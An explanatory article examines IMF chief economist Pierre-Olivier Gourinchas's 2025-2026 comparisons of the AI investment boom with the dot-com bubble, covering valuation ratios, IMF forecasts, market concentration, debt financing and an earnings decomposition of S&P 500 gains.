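# Gourinchas's January 2026 comparison of the AI boom with the eve of the dot-com crash

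## The dot-com crash and the measures used to compare it with the AI boom

On January 19, 2026, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared the artificial intelligence (AI) boom with the dot-com bubble, the surge in internet and telecom shares that collapsed in 2000. He said markets had not reached the same "frothiness", but he saw a risk of a correction (a marked fall in share prices from a recent high) if AI did not bring the productivity and profits investors expected. PYMNTS reported the remark from a press briefing in *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*. It drew notice because of the forecast that came with it. In the *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), IMF staff raised their projection for global growth that year to 3.3 percent, named technology investment as one of its main supports, and put disappointment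 over AI first among the risks.

### The chief economist and the two reports

The IMF is an organization of some 190 countries that monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty. Its chief economist, formally the Economic Counsellor and Director of the Research Department, leads its research on the global economy, according to the IMF's profile of the current holder, *Silvana Tenreyro* (2026). The Bretton Woods Project's *Pierre‑Olivier Gourinchas steps down as the IMF’s Chief Economist* (2026) reports that Gourinchas left the post in mid-2026 to return to the University of California, Berkeley.

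Two IMF publications matter for the comparison. The *World Economic Outlook* (WEO) is the Fund's main forecast, which the staff issue in April and October and update in January and July. The *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), also issued twice a year, covers weak points in the financial system. A different department, Monetary and Capital Markets, produces it under Tobias Adrian. Roughly, the WEO deals with how a fall in share prices would affect output, and the GFSR with how the losses would spread through banks and investment funds. The Fund started the GFSR only in 2002, when the Nasdaq had already lost most of its value, so there is no issue from the eve of the crash to compare with the current ones.

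### The boom and the crash, 1995 to 2002

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange where most young technology companies list, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to a close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 of the largest US companies and is the usual gauge of the broad market, rose from 459 to 1,527 over much the same period. Both then fell for two and a half years. At the low of October 9, 2002, the Nasdaq had lost 78 percent and the S&P 500 about 49 percent. The S&P 500 returned to its old peak in 2007, and the Nasdaq in 2015.

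Near the end of the rise, in 1999, the Nasdaq gained 85.6 percent, and shares in the wireless company Qualcomm gained more than 2,600 percent. But more stocks fell than rose that year, because investors were selling shares in slower-growing companies to buy internet stocks.

Meanwhile the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its policy interest rate by 175 basis points (1.75 percentage points) between June 1999 and May 2000 to contain inflation, as Gourinchas recalled in his foreword to the October 2025 WEO, the IMF's *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025). Many people blame those increases for the crash, and the timing loosely fits, since the Nasdaq peaked after four of the six. But the internet companies also had serious problems of their own. On March 20 the financial weekly *Barron's* warned on its cover that they were running out of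 cash, and in one week in April the Nasdaq fell 25 percent.

A shallow US recession followed, from March to November 2001. Output fell by less than 1 percent, and much of the weakness came from technology spending. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a 2004 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Doms calculated that business investment in computers, software and communications equipment added about three quarters of a percentage point to US growth in each year from 1998 to 2000, then subtracted 0.4 points in 2001. This investment made up about 4 percent of the economy.

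Less of that investment was a mistake than the word "bubble" suggests. Doms compared actual spending with the predictions of a Federal Reserve model in which firms buy more equipment as its price falls. Computer prices were dropping by about a fifth a year, and this alone accounted for most of the growth in investment through 1998. Actual and predicted growth diverged late in the boom. The model predicted a 14.7 percent increase in 1999, but investment rose 20.5 percent. For 2001 it predicted a 7.9 percent increase, but investment fell 7.8 percent. Productivity grew strongly throughout, which would be unlikely if companies everywhere were buying useless machines. Doms attributed the clear overspending to the dot-com companies and the telecom carriers.

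### Shares in one half, debt in the other

People often run those two groups together, and arguments about AI go wrong as a result, because they failed in different ways.

The dot-coms were young companies that sold goods, services or advertising over the internet. They raised money from venture capital funds and then from the stock market, often before they had made any profit and sometimes before they had much revenue. They spent it on marketing, hoping to grow large before their rivals did. Once investors stopped buying new shares, a company with heavy losses could operate only until its cash ran out. Pets.com, an online pet shop backed by Amazon, closed in November 2000, nine months after going public. By then internet stocks had typically fallen by three quarters from their highs, and about $1.755 trillion of market value had been lost. Shareholders bore most of the losses because the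 companies had borrowed little.

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecom boom from 1997 and traces it to changes in technology and regulation. Those changes made forecasts of the industry's future very uncertain, and the forecasts turned out to be very inaccurate. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the US market to new competitors. Over the next five years, the industry put more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, into fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Richard Thayer, a telecom consultant, told Charles Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed in 2003, that on the main streets of Washington, D.C., each company was laying fiber next to fiber another company had laid the month before. The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

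Nearly all of the cost of such a network comes before the first customer, and carrying extra traffic afterwards costs almost nothing. When several owners have spare cable on the same route, each gains by cutting its price to fill it, and the price drops far below what any of them needs to pay interest on its debt, which stays the same size. Noam (2006), an economist at Columbia University, put the telecom industry's accumulated debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion, while capital spending by network firms dropped by half. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Bond investors in the failed carriers got back just over 20 cents on the dollar.

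Andy Cates, in Haver Analytics' *Are We In An AI Bubble?* (2026), writes that the telecom boom financed its capacity "almost entirely with leverage" (borrowed money). Judging by Noam's figures, this seems a little too simple. Telecom shareholders lost, on paper, about four times what the industry owed, so there was a share bubble in telecom too. The debt added a second round of losses, among lenders, and delayed the failures. Dot-coms were closing within months of the peak, whereas the biggest telecom failures came two years later.

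Cisco Systems sold networking equipment to both internet companies and telecom carriers. It was profitable and had real customers, but its shares still lost about 80 percent of their value. Other equipment makers, including Lucent, had lent carriers the money to buy their products. This was an early case of what analysts now call circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that commits to buy from it. When a carrier failed, its supplier lost both the sale and the loan.

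EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) makes a related distinction between a financial bubble, in which hopes of further gains push asset prices far above their underlying value, and a bubble in the real economy, in which companies build much more than anyone will need for years. The dot-com era had both. Pointing to the large profits of today's AI companies therefore answers the comparison with Pets.com but does little to rule out overbuilding like WorldCom's.

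### The yardsticks

Most economists use "bubble" to mean a rise in prices well beyond what future profits can justify. Nobody can observe a bubble directly, because future profits are unknown. Overvaluation, the gap between a market's price and an estimate of its fundamental value, is hard to measure for the same reason. The debate therefore relies on comparing a handful of ratios with their values in 2000.

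| Measure | Formula | Calculation with figures from around the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing price-earnings ratio | share price ÷ earnings per share over the past 12 months | S&P 500, end of 1999: 1,469 ÷ $48.2 ≈ 30 |
| Forward price-earnings ratio | share price ÷ earnings per share that analysts forecast for the next 12 months | S&P 500, March 24, 2000: 1,527 ÷ $61 ≈ 25 |
| Cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) | share price ÷ average inflation-adjusted earnings per share over ten years | S&P 500, December 1999: 1,429 ÷ $32.3 ≈ 44 |
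| Market value to GDP | total value of a country's listed shares ÷ its annual output | United States, 2001: $14.0 trillion ÷ $10.6 trillion ≈ 132% |
| Technology investment share | business spending on computers, software and communications equipment ÷ GDP | United States, 2000: $402 billion ÷ $10.25 trillion ≈ 3.9% |
| Leverage | debt ÷ equity or earnings for a company; debt ÷ GDP for a whole sector | US nonfinancial companies, 2000: about $4.6 trillion ÷ $10.25 trillion ≈ 45% |

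The CAPE figure comes from the data of the economist Robert Shiller, who devised the measure, and the investment figure comes from Doms. Adrian and Gourinchas (2026) chose 132 percent as the benchmark for their comparison in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*.

The **trailing price-earnings ratio** is the simplest of the ratios and uses profits that companies have actually reported. But profits collapse in a recession, sometimes faster than prices. At the end of 2001 the S&P 500 stood a quarter below its peak, but earnings had halved to about $25 a share and the ratio had climbed to 46, which made shares look much more expensive than before the crash. Loss-making companies also inflate an index's ratio because their losses reduce its total earnings. That is one reason why estimates for the Nasdaq in 2000 run as high as 200. Cisco, however, was profitable, and Ren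 and Reinicke (2026) note in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* that at one point in 2000 investors paid more than 200 times its earnings of the previous 12 months.

The forward price-earnings ratio uses forecast earnings, which makes sense for companies that are growing quickly. But the mood that drives prices also affects analysts' forecasts. In March 2000, a ratio of 25 implied that companies would earn about $61 a share over the following year, yet they reported $25 in 2001. Part of the gap arose because analysts usually leave one-off write-offs out of their forecasts, but most of the growth they expected also did not happen. The forward ratio is therefore least reliable when expected profits turn out to be wrong, which is the case Gourinchas was worried about.

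CAPE averages earnings over ten years, which removes the distortion that recessions cause but makes the measure slow to reflect lasting changes in profits. A company whose profits have permanently doubled will look expensive for years because the average still includes the old, lower earnings. CAPE also doesn't help investors time a crash. It passed its 1929 high in mid-1997, and the S&P 500 then rose by more than half over nearly three years before crashing. An investor who sold on that signal would have missed those gains.

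**Market value to GDP.** Large US companies earn a good part of their profits abroad, which adds to their market value, but US GDP does not include what they produce there. The ratio also rises when profits take a larger share of national income or when private companies list their shares, whether or not shares are overpriced. Adrian and Gourinchas measured the increase since the dot-com era from 2001, when the crash was well under way. Common estimates of the ratio at the peak are higher, at roughly 140 to 150 percent, so starting from 2001 makes the increase look somewhat larger than it was.

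**Technology investment share.** Doms's growth rates imply that technology investment was about $210 billion in 1995, or 2.7 percent of GDP, so the share rose by about 1.2 points in five years. IMF data show the same increase, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. A country that starts from a high share can reach a record level after a small rise, so its boom can accurately be called the biggest in decades, judged by the level, or modest, judged by the change. The measure leaves out buildings and power supply, which are a large part of the cost of a data center. It also counts dollars, and each dollar was buying more equipment every year. In the late 1990s, spending grew by 14 percent a year, while the quantity of equipment and software grew by 24 percent.

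**Leverage.** If a company has $100 of assets and $80 of debt, its shareholders' equity is $20 and its ratio of debt to equity is 4. If the assets lose a tenth of their value, the shareholders lose half their money, whereas without debt they would lose a tenth. If the assets lose a quarter, the lenders lose money too. An average for the whole economy can easily miss this danger. Corporate debt of 45 percent of GDP was not extraordinary in 2000, because the reckless borrowing was concentrated in one industry. Ratios for single companies are reliable only if their accounts are honest, and WorldCom's were not. In June 2002 it admitted to having booked $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which made its earnings look larger and its debts more manageable.

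Cates uses a different indicator, the corporate sector's financial balance, which is roughly what companies take in minus what they spend, including on investment. In the dot-com years, the balance fell deep into deficit as investment surged and companies used outside money to spend far more than their cash flow. Its advantage is that it can turn before debts have piled up, but it too is a total for all companies, so one company's surplus can hide another's deficit.

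## October 2025: the IMF's first comparison with the dot-com boom

Gourinchas had already compared AI with the dot-com boom three months before his January remark. The IMF released its autumn WEO on October 14, 2025, at its annual meetings in Washington. He made the comparison at the press briefing, to the Financial Times and Reuters, in a blog post and in the WEO's foreword. That month he also gave a rough figure for how far the boom had gone and explained why he thought the banks would probably survive its end.

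The IMF discussed AI because it helped explain why an earlier forecast had been too gloomy. In April the IMF had expected tariffs to slow US growth to 1.8 percent in 2025. By October it expected 2 percent, and Gourinchas attributed much of the difference to a surge in AI investment, according to the Financial Times' *AI investment boom shielding US from sharp slowdown, says IMF* (2025). In the WEO, IMF staff wrote that spending on homes and commercial buildings had fallen, and that the surge in equipment and software had masked this weakness. In the GFSR, published the same day, IMF staff calculated that information-processing equipment, their stand-in for AI data centers, had contributed about 57 percent of US growth since late 2024. This probably overstates how much growth depended on AI data centers, because much of the equipment was imported and imports subtract from GDP.

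Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had made a similar comparison six days earlier. According to Kitco's *IMF chief says global economy doing 'better than feared,' risks remain* (2025), she said valuations were heading toward levels last seen in the internet boom and that an abrupt change of mood could drag down world growth. At the briefing, Gourinchas spoke of "echoes" of the late 1990s. "It was the internet then, it is AI now," he said, according to Rugaber's *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’* (Associated Press, 2025).

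Gourinchas said nobody could tell for sure whether a correction would follow (Quartz, 2025). The Brussels Times' *IMF compares AI boom on stock markets to 1990s dot-com bubble* quotes him as adding that "our job is to point out risks". The article is undated but places his remarks on a Tuesday, which fits October 14 and rules out the January briefing, held on a Monday.

In October 2025, the IMF's main worry was still tariffs rather than AI. Gourinchas (2025) warned in *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces* that further tariff increases, together with supply-chain disruptions, could lower global output by 0.3 percent in 2026. He listed AI first among four other risks, followed by China's property slump, strained public finances and political pressure on central banks.

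### How the boom could push up interest rates

Gourinchas explained the mechanism most fully in his foreword to the IMF forecast. Optimism about a new technology leads investors to bid up the shares of companies that might profit from it. Those companies then invest more. Households that own the shares feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect.

All of this spending is happening now, while the extra output expected from AI will come later, if at all. "The economy is not really producing more yet; it's promises about the future," Gourinchas told the Financial Times. Until output rises, the spending adds to demand for roughly the same quantity of goods and workers, so prices rise faster.

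The foreword adds that the boom could raise the neutral interest rate, the rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. When companies want to borrow and invest more, and households save less because they feel rich, it takes a higher rate to keep spending in line with output. If the neutral rate rose from 3 to 3.5 percent and the central bank kept its own rate at 3 percent, its unchanged policy would become stimulative. To keep inflation down, it would have to raise rates, as the Federal Reserve did in 1999 and 2000.

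Gourinchas expected the Fed to cut rates by another three quarters of a point in 2025 and 2026, rather than repeat those increases, but he thought the boom would limit how much further it could cut. So in practice "tighter policies" meant fewer cuts, at least at first. US inflation was already higher than expected. The IMF's projection for 2025 was now 2.7 percent, up from 1.9 percent a year earlier, though tariffs and lower immigration accounted for part of the increase.

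In the foreword, Gourinchas also described the opposite danger, that AI profits fall short of expectations. He wrote that this often happens with new general-purpose technologies (those that most of the economy can use, like electricity). If profits did fall short, share prices would drop and the wealth effect would reverse.

He presented these as alternatives, but one can lead to the other. Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits many years away, and AI companies' share prices depend heavily on such profits. If a boom lasts long enough to force the Fed to raise rates, those higher rates could end it, even if the technology works.

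According to the foreword, productivity gains from AI could add 0.4 percent to global output in the near term. In an October IMF scenario that Adrian and Gourinchas cited again in January, a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter financial conditions, would cut global growth by 0.4 percent.

### "Half, or two-thirds of the way there"

Gourinchas told the Financial Times that neither the investment surge nor share valuations had reached dot-com levels, "but we're maybe half, or two-thirds of the way there". The newspaper printed no calculation to support this estimate.

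AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4 percent of US GDP since 2022, according to IMF figures reported that day. That was less than a third of the 1.2 percent rise during the dot-com boom, between 1995 and 2000. David Lawder of Reuters reported the figures in an interview with Gourinchas, which the insurance trade publication Carrier Management reprinted.

However, the dot-com rise averaged about 0.24 points a year over five years, while the AI rise had averaged at most 0.13 points a year over about three, roughly half the earlier pace. Gourinchas may have had something like this in mind, but he may equally have been giving an overall impression of investment and share prices together.

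Both figures measure the increase in spending from a starting date, not the level of spending. The dot-com figure excludes what companies were already spending in 1995, and the AI figure excludes what they were spending in 2022, when Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta already had large data center programs. Quartz cites an estimate that AI capital spending would reach 2 percent of US GDP in 2025. That is at least five times the IMF's number, but the two need not contradict each other, since the estimate Quartz cites measures the level.

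The rise in spending is the better guide to how much the boom has added to demand, and so to growth and inflation, because spending that holds steady adds nothing to growth. The level of spending matters more for what could go wrong, because it shows how much new equipment has to earn a return each year and how much spending companies could cut. In a bust, companies can cut spending below its level before the boom, so a large fall can follow a small rise. Gourinchas's comparison therefore supports his view that the AI boom had added less to demand than the dot-com boom did, but it is less useful for judging the possible damage.

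The size of each rise also depends on the starting year. The dot-com comparison starts in 1995, before most of the internet boom, while the AI comparison starts in 2022, after several years of heavy investment in cloud computing. An earlier starting year for AI would probably give a larger rise.

### Who would bear the losses

Gourinchas told Reuters that a dot-com-style bust was possible but was less likely to become a systemic crisis, one that disables the financial system as the collapse of US housing did in 2008, because cash-rich technology companies were paying for the investment themselves. "This is not financed by debt," he said, so in a correction "some shareholders, some equity holders, may lose out", but the losses would not necessarily reach the banks.

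Gourinchas said a fall in AI shares could still make investors more cautious in general, and a wider fall in asset prices could then put nonbank financial institutions, such as investment funds, under stress. "But it's not a direct link," he told Reuters.

According to Lawder's article, investment in 1999 was also "not built on leverage". This is true of the dot-coms, which were funded by shareholders, but not of the telecom carriers, which borrowed most of what they spent. If the AI boom was free of debt, it was safer than the dot-com boom in this respect, and Gourinchas could have made a stronger case than the one in the article.

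But the WEO itself described the boom as partly funded by debt. In its chapter on risks, IMF staff wrote that an AI bust "could rival the dot-com crash of 2000–01 in severity", for two reasons: a few technology companies dominated the share indexes, and private credit (loans from investment funds and other nonbanks) was funding "much of the industry's expansion". The second reason is hard to reconcile with what Gourinchas told Reuters on the day his own department published the WEO. Perhaps he was thinking of the largest companies and the IMF staff were thinking of smaller ones and data center developers, but neither passage contains that distinction.

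### How IMF staff estimated the overvaluation

The other half of Gourinchas's claim, that valuations were less stretched than in 2000, had better support. In early October the forward price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 was higher than it had been about 96 percent of the time since 1990. The economy and the companies in the index have changed a great deal since then, so IMF staff asked what ratio current conditions would justify, rather than treating the high ratio as proof of overvaluation.

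Their model relates the index to earnings growth, the equity risk premium (the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds) and the term premium (the extra return for holding long-term bonds instead of short-term ones). Nobody can observe these directly, and economists have several possible stand-ins for each, so the staff ran the model with many combinations, drawing random samples from the previous five years of weekly data. This produced 3,600 estimates of fair value for each date. They then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the versions that explained past prices better.

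The average put the fair ratio at about the 81st percentile. So by the staff's estimate, American shares should have been expensive, but less expensive than they were. The report gives the overvaluation as "about 10 percentage points", which is confusing because the 96th and 81st percentiles are 15 points apart. The explanation seems to be in a note to the accompanying chart, which defines the gap as the percent difference between the actual and estimated values. If so, shares cost about 10 percent more than their estimated fair value, and a fall of about 9 percent would have closed the gap. After March 2000 the S&P 500 lost 49 percent. The staff found that the gap had been larger in several earlier episodes, including the dot-com bubble.

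One reason for caution about this result is that the model estimates fair value from a five-year window of data. If shares stay expensive for long enough, the high prices become part of that data, and the measured gap shrinks even if shares haven't become cheaper. This was also true in the late 1990s, however, and the model still finds a larger gap then.

The model also shares a weakness with the forward price-earnings ratio. If expected profits are too high, its estimate of fair value will be too high as well, and it will show only a modest overvaluation just before profits fall far short of expectations.

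### Seven companies, a third of the index

The GFSR called concentration "of greater concern" than the overvaluation. Information technology companies made up 35 percent of the S&P 500, about the same share as in the dot-com bubble. But the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) alone made up 33 percent. The two groups only partly overlap, because the index's compilers class Amazon and Tesla as consumer companies and Alphabet and Meta as communications companies.

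The staff measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the companies' squared shares of the total. Squaring gives large companies disproportionate weight. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. That number is 500 for 500 equal companies, but about 61 if seven equal companies hold 33 percent and 493 equal companies share the rest. The true figure for the S&P 500 must be lower than 61, because the companies within each group also differ in size.

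By this measure, the American market was substantially more concentrated than during the dot-com bubble. The effective number of companies in the index, as a share of the total, had dropped about 20 percentage points in ten years. This share had changed much less in the main European, British, Japanese and Chinese indexes.

Newspapers covered this finding more than the valuation model. The Irish Times headlined its article *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns*, and added that AI-related companies had accounted for around 80 percent of the US market's gains in 2025.

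Concentration makes the whole market depend on forecasts of profit margins at seven companies. In 2000 an investor could lose heavily on internet shares while many ordinary companies, which had missed the boom, held their value. That protection is weaker when seven companies make up a third of the index. Concentration does not show that shares are overpriced, though. The seven are very profitable and ought to be worth a lot, and during 2025 analysts had raised their forecasts of the seven's profit margins while cutting those for the other companies in the index.

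This concentration also affects people who never chose to invest in AI. Shares made up about 30 percent of American households' assets, according to the GFSR, and much of the increase since the financial crisis came through retirement accounts and funds that track the S&P 500. Someone who bought an S&P 500 fund to spread their risk was putting 33 cents of every dollar into the same seven companies.

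## January 2026: what Gourinchas said and the IMF analysis behind it

Gourinchas's comparison became widely known through remarks that came out on January 19, 2026, the day the IMF published its January WEO update and the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of politicians and executives opened in Davos. "There is a risk of a correction, a market correction," he said, if the expected gains in productivity and profitability from AI "are not realised". He added that markets had not yet reached the "levels of market frothiness" of the dot-com bubble, but there were still reasons for concern. The Financial Times reported his remarks, and other outlets repeated them.

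PYMNTS attributes the remark to a press briefing on the update, not an interview. This was probably not the IMF's public press conference that morning at the National Bank of Belgium in Brussels, because the word "frothiness" does not appear in the IMF's transcript, *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026). Other outlets also printed remarks that are not in the transcript. Semafor's *IMF lifts global growth outlook on AI boom* (2026) quotes him on a world economy "coming out ahead of what we were expecting", and *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks* quotes him telling reporters about "tailwinds from the AI and tech investment boom". So he seems to have briefed journalists separately, perhaps before the release.

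"Not yet" is weaker than "far from" because it leaves open how close markets were to dot-com levels and allows that they might get there. Repeating the remark as a reassurance loses that difference. Gourinchas had also said "not yet" in October, about both investment and valuations, before telling the Financial Times that the boom was perhaps half or two-thirds of the way. *IMF warns global economy could be shaken if AI boom falters* (Yoon, 2026) has him saying that things had not yet "cooled" to the extent seen in the dot-com bubble, which loses his point. But Yoon was summarizing the Financial Times article and reports no stronger warning from Gourinchas.

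Gourinchas gave no probability and no date. He also combined expectations about productivity and profitability, which do not always go together. A new technology can make the whole economy more productive while competition passes most of the benefit on to customers, leaving little profit for the companies that built it. Something like this happened with the internet. US productivity grew strongly through the dot-com boom, but carriers that had laid the cables still went bankrupt. AI shares could therefore fall even if AI raises productivity as much as people hope.

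### The forecast

In the update, IMF staff projected global growth of 3.3 percent in 2026, the same as their estimate for 2025, and 3.2 percent in 2027. The 2026 projection was 0.2 percentage points higher than the one in October.

The IMF raised its US growth forecast by 0.3 points to 2.4 percent, mainly because of a strong third quarter in 2025 and a rebound after the federal government shutdown rather than AI. It expected technology spending to lose some momentum, so the forecast did not depend on the boom speeding up.

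The staff also estimated that a pickup in technology spending had added about 0.3 percentage points to annualized US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. This looks small beside the 57 percent of growth that the October GFSR attributed to information-processing equipment. The two figures probably measure different things, since the GFSR counted the equipment's whole contribution and the January estimate seems to include only the pickup. Still, the smaller number is a reason to doubt that the US economy was growing only because of data centers.

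The staff judged that risks "remain tilted to the downside", meaning they worried more about growth falling short of the forecast than exceeding it. They listed an AI disappointment first and a flare-up in trade tensions second, whereas in October their main worry had been tariffs.

The order may not mean much, because the staff had frozen their numbers at the end of December, before President Trump threatened European countries with new tariffs over Greenland in the days leading up to publication. At the press conference, Gourinchas called trade and geopolitical tensions "among the most pressing risks", and several reporters asked about them. Only one reporter, Alessandra Migliaccio of Bloomberg News, asked what the IMF was watching for signs that a bubble was about to burst.

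### The argument of the blog post

Gourinchas made the comparison in his opening remarks in Brussels and, at more length, in a blog post he published that morning with Tobias Adrian. He had written the October post alone. The update itself does not mention the dot-com boom.

Adrian and Gourinchas begin with investment. Business spending on information technology had reached its highest share of US output since 2001, a level they call "broadly similar" to that of the dot-com years. This is a likeness, and the figures the IMF supplied in October had not shown it. Those figures tracked the rise in AI-related investment, while the blog post is about the level of all technology spending. (At the press conference Gourinchas went further and said that the share was at an "all-time high". That is hard to square with "since 2001", and the written version is probably the more careful one.)

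The difference they see is that the share had risen more gradually this time, "accelerating markedly only last year". A gradual rise is reassuring because it gives companies time to find out whether customers want what they have built. But the recent acceleration makes it much less reassuring. Doms found that overspending came late in the dot-com boom too, so a boom that ran fairly calmly for two years and sped up in its third could be following the same course.

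The total value of US shares had grown relative to GDP at a similar pace in both booms. But price-earnings ratios had risen less in the current boom, "given more robust earnings", and the case for a smaller bubble depends mainly on this difference.

A simple identity connects the two:

market value ÷ GDP = (market value ÷ earnings) × (earnings ÷ GDP)

Suppose the ratio of market value to GDP rises by half in each of two booms. In the first, profits grow only as fast as GDP, so the price-earnings ratio also rises by half. In the second, profits rise by a quarter relative to GDP, so the price-earnings ratio rises by only a fifth (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5). The numbers are invented, but the dot-com boom was closer to the first case, and Adrian and Gourinchas describe the AI boom as closer to the second.

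The reassurance therefore depends on profits holding up. If earnings in the second case fell back to their old share of GDP and share prices didn't change, the price-earnings ratio would rise by half, as in the first case, even if investors were no more enthusiastic. The blog post concedes that some of those profits also depend on accounting choices, because companies have to decide how many years their AI chips will last.

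Gourinchas had seemed less impressed by this difference in October 2025. According to Michael West Media's *AI investment boom could lead to bust, IMF warns*, he said then that AI's productivity gains had not yet appeared in the economy, and drew a parallel with internet stocks whose valuations often had no basis in revenues. These remarks are consistent with his January argument, because a company can profit from AI before the wider economy does, for example by selling chips to companies that hope to profit later. Strong earnings in 2025 were therefore not in themselves evidence that AI was making its users more productive.

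### "About half"

From this, Adrian and Gourinchas conclude that the potential overvaluation of the broad US share index was "only about half that of the dot-com episode". This is the most precise statement either of them made about the comparison in January, and the hardest to check. They attribute it to "our analysis" but don't describe the method, give the two overvaluation figures being compared, or say which date in the dot-com years they used. These details aren't in the update or the press conference either. In Brussels, Gourinchas gave no fraction, saying that overvaluation "remains modest so far" compared with the dot-com episode.

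The most likely source of the January estimate is the valuation model that Adrian's department had published in the October GFSR, which put the S&P 500 about 10 percent above its fair value. If the estimate came from that model and the gap had not changed much, the dot-com overvaluation would have been about twice as large, or around 20 percent. A fall of 17 percent would have removed it, but the index fell 49 percent. The model could still be sound, because prices often fall below fair value in a crash, and fair value drops when profits collapse, as they did in 2001. But in that case, half the overvaluation would not imply that a crash would be half as large.

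Other methods would give different answers. If US shares cost twice their fair value in 2000, they were overvalued by 100 percent. Half that overvaluation, 50 percent, would mean shares had to fall by a third to reach fair value. "About half" could therefore describe a market due for either an ordinary bad year or a crash.

The estimate also averages the AI companies with the rest of the index, so it doesn't show how overvalued AI shares are. In October, seven large technology companies made up 33 percent of the S&P 500. If their shares were priced 50 percent above their worth and every other share was priced correctly, the index would be only about 12 percent too expensive. The same averaging applied in 2000, when many ordinary companies were cheap, so the comparison between the two periods may well be fair.

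This "half" is not comparable with the "half, or two-thirds" of October, so it does not show that the market had become a little safer. The October figure was a rough impression that covered investment as well as share prices, while the January one covers share prices alone. Despite the smaller overvaluation, Adrian and Gourinchas gave three reasons why even a modest correction could do considerable harm, including that the stock market had become much larger relative to the economy.

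### What had changed since October

| Subject | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology investment | AI-related investment up by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, against 1.2% in the dot-com boom | Information technology's share of GDP "broadly similar" to the dot-com boom, after a more gradual rise |
| Share prices | Less stretched than in 2000 | Overvaluation about half that of the dot-com episode |
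| Debt | "This is not financed by debt" | Debt financing "becoming more prevalent" |
| Interest rates | A continued boom would leave less room for cuts | A continued boom could require increases, and a crash would require fast cuts |
| First risk to the forecast | Tariffs | Disappointment over AI |

Gourinchas still thought that share prices were less stretched than in 2000 and that a correction was possible, and he still used the October scenario to estimate what a moderate one would cost. His advice on interest rates also changed little, though he now stressed that central banks had to be ready to raise or cut them.

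Gourinchas sounded more concerned about debt in January than in October. In October, Carrier Management reported, he had said that technology companies were paying for the boom with their own cash. Three months later, he and Adrian wrote that borrowing was increasing as the expansion sped up, and that it could "amplify shocks" if the returns did not come.

The IMF staff were more specific in the update's box on financial stability. Some AI companies had high debt ratios, and the cost of insuring their lenders against a default had risen. Share prices had already been volatile in November, when investors began to doubt the returns on AI. The staff also warned that circular deals among large AI companies made it harder to tell who owned what and how much it was worth.

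This was probably in part a response to events, since "becoming more prevalent" describes something in progress. But Gourinchas was also catching up with his own department's staff, who had already pointed to private credit in the October WEO.

He gave his fullest explanation in his answer to Migliaccio. Valuations and profits, he said, "look actually pretty good when you compare things to the dot-com episode". Many of the companies investing in AI had robust earnings, and had used them to finance "a big part of their investment so far". But the investment they were planning would "vastly exceed" their cash flow, so they would need outside funding, some of it debt. "And that's when things become a little bit more dangerous," he said. The IMF was watching for rising leverage, opaque financing, and any uncertainty about who would take the losses if the market fell.

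This weakened the most reassuring part of his October assessment, in which he expected banks to withstand a crash because shareholders would bear the losses. That reasoning holds only while shareholders are funding the investment. In January 2026, companies' earnings could be strong enough to justify their high share prices but still too small to pay for the data centers they had promised to build.

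## Share prices and earnings at the start of 2026

Adrian and Gourinchas argued in January 2026 that valuations were less stretched in the AI boom than in the dot-com boom because companies were earning more. Published figures for the S&P 500 are enough to check much of this argument, and they show that it is weaker than it sounds.

### What drove the two rises

The level of a share index equals its earnings per share times its price-earnings ratio:

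price = earnings per share × (price ÷ earnings per share)

The index can rise because companies earn more or because investors pay more for each dollar of earnings. Estrada (2025) separates these two causes for American shares over periods of one to 20 years.

NYU Stern, New York University's business school, publishes the index's year-end level and earnings back to 1960. Its figures give this result for the two booms:

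| | End of 1994 to end of 1999 | End of 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 459 → 1,469 (×3.20) | 3,840 → 6,846 (×1.78) |
| Earnings per share | $31.75 → $51.68 (×1.63) | $219.49 → $271.52 (×1.24) |
| Price-earnings ratio | 14.5 → 28.4 (×1.97) | 17.5 → 25.2 (×1.44) |
| Earnings growth per year | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Rise in the ratio per year | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| Part of the index's rise due to earnings | 42% | 37% |

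The last row uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition (for the AI boom, log 1.24 ÷ log 1.78 ≈ 37 percent). The year-end dates leave out the last 4 percent of the rise to March 2000 and a gain of 1.4 percent in the first half of January 2026, but neither omission makes much difference.

As Adrian and Gourinchas wrote, the price-earnings ratio had risen less in the AI boom than in the dot-com boom. This was mainly because the AI boom had lasted three years, compared with five for the dot-com boom. Per year, the ratio had risen almost as fast as in the 1990s. There is less evidence for the "more robust earnings", since earnings grew more slowly than in the late 1990s.

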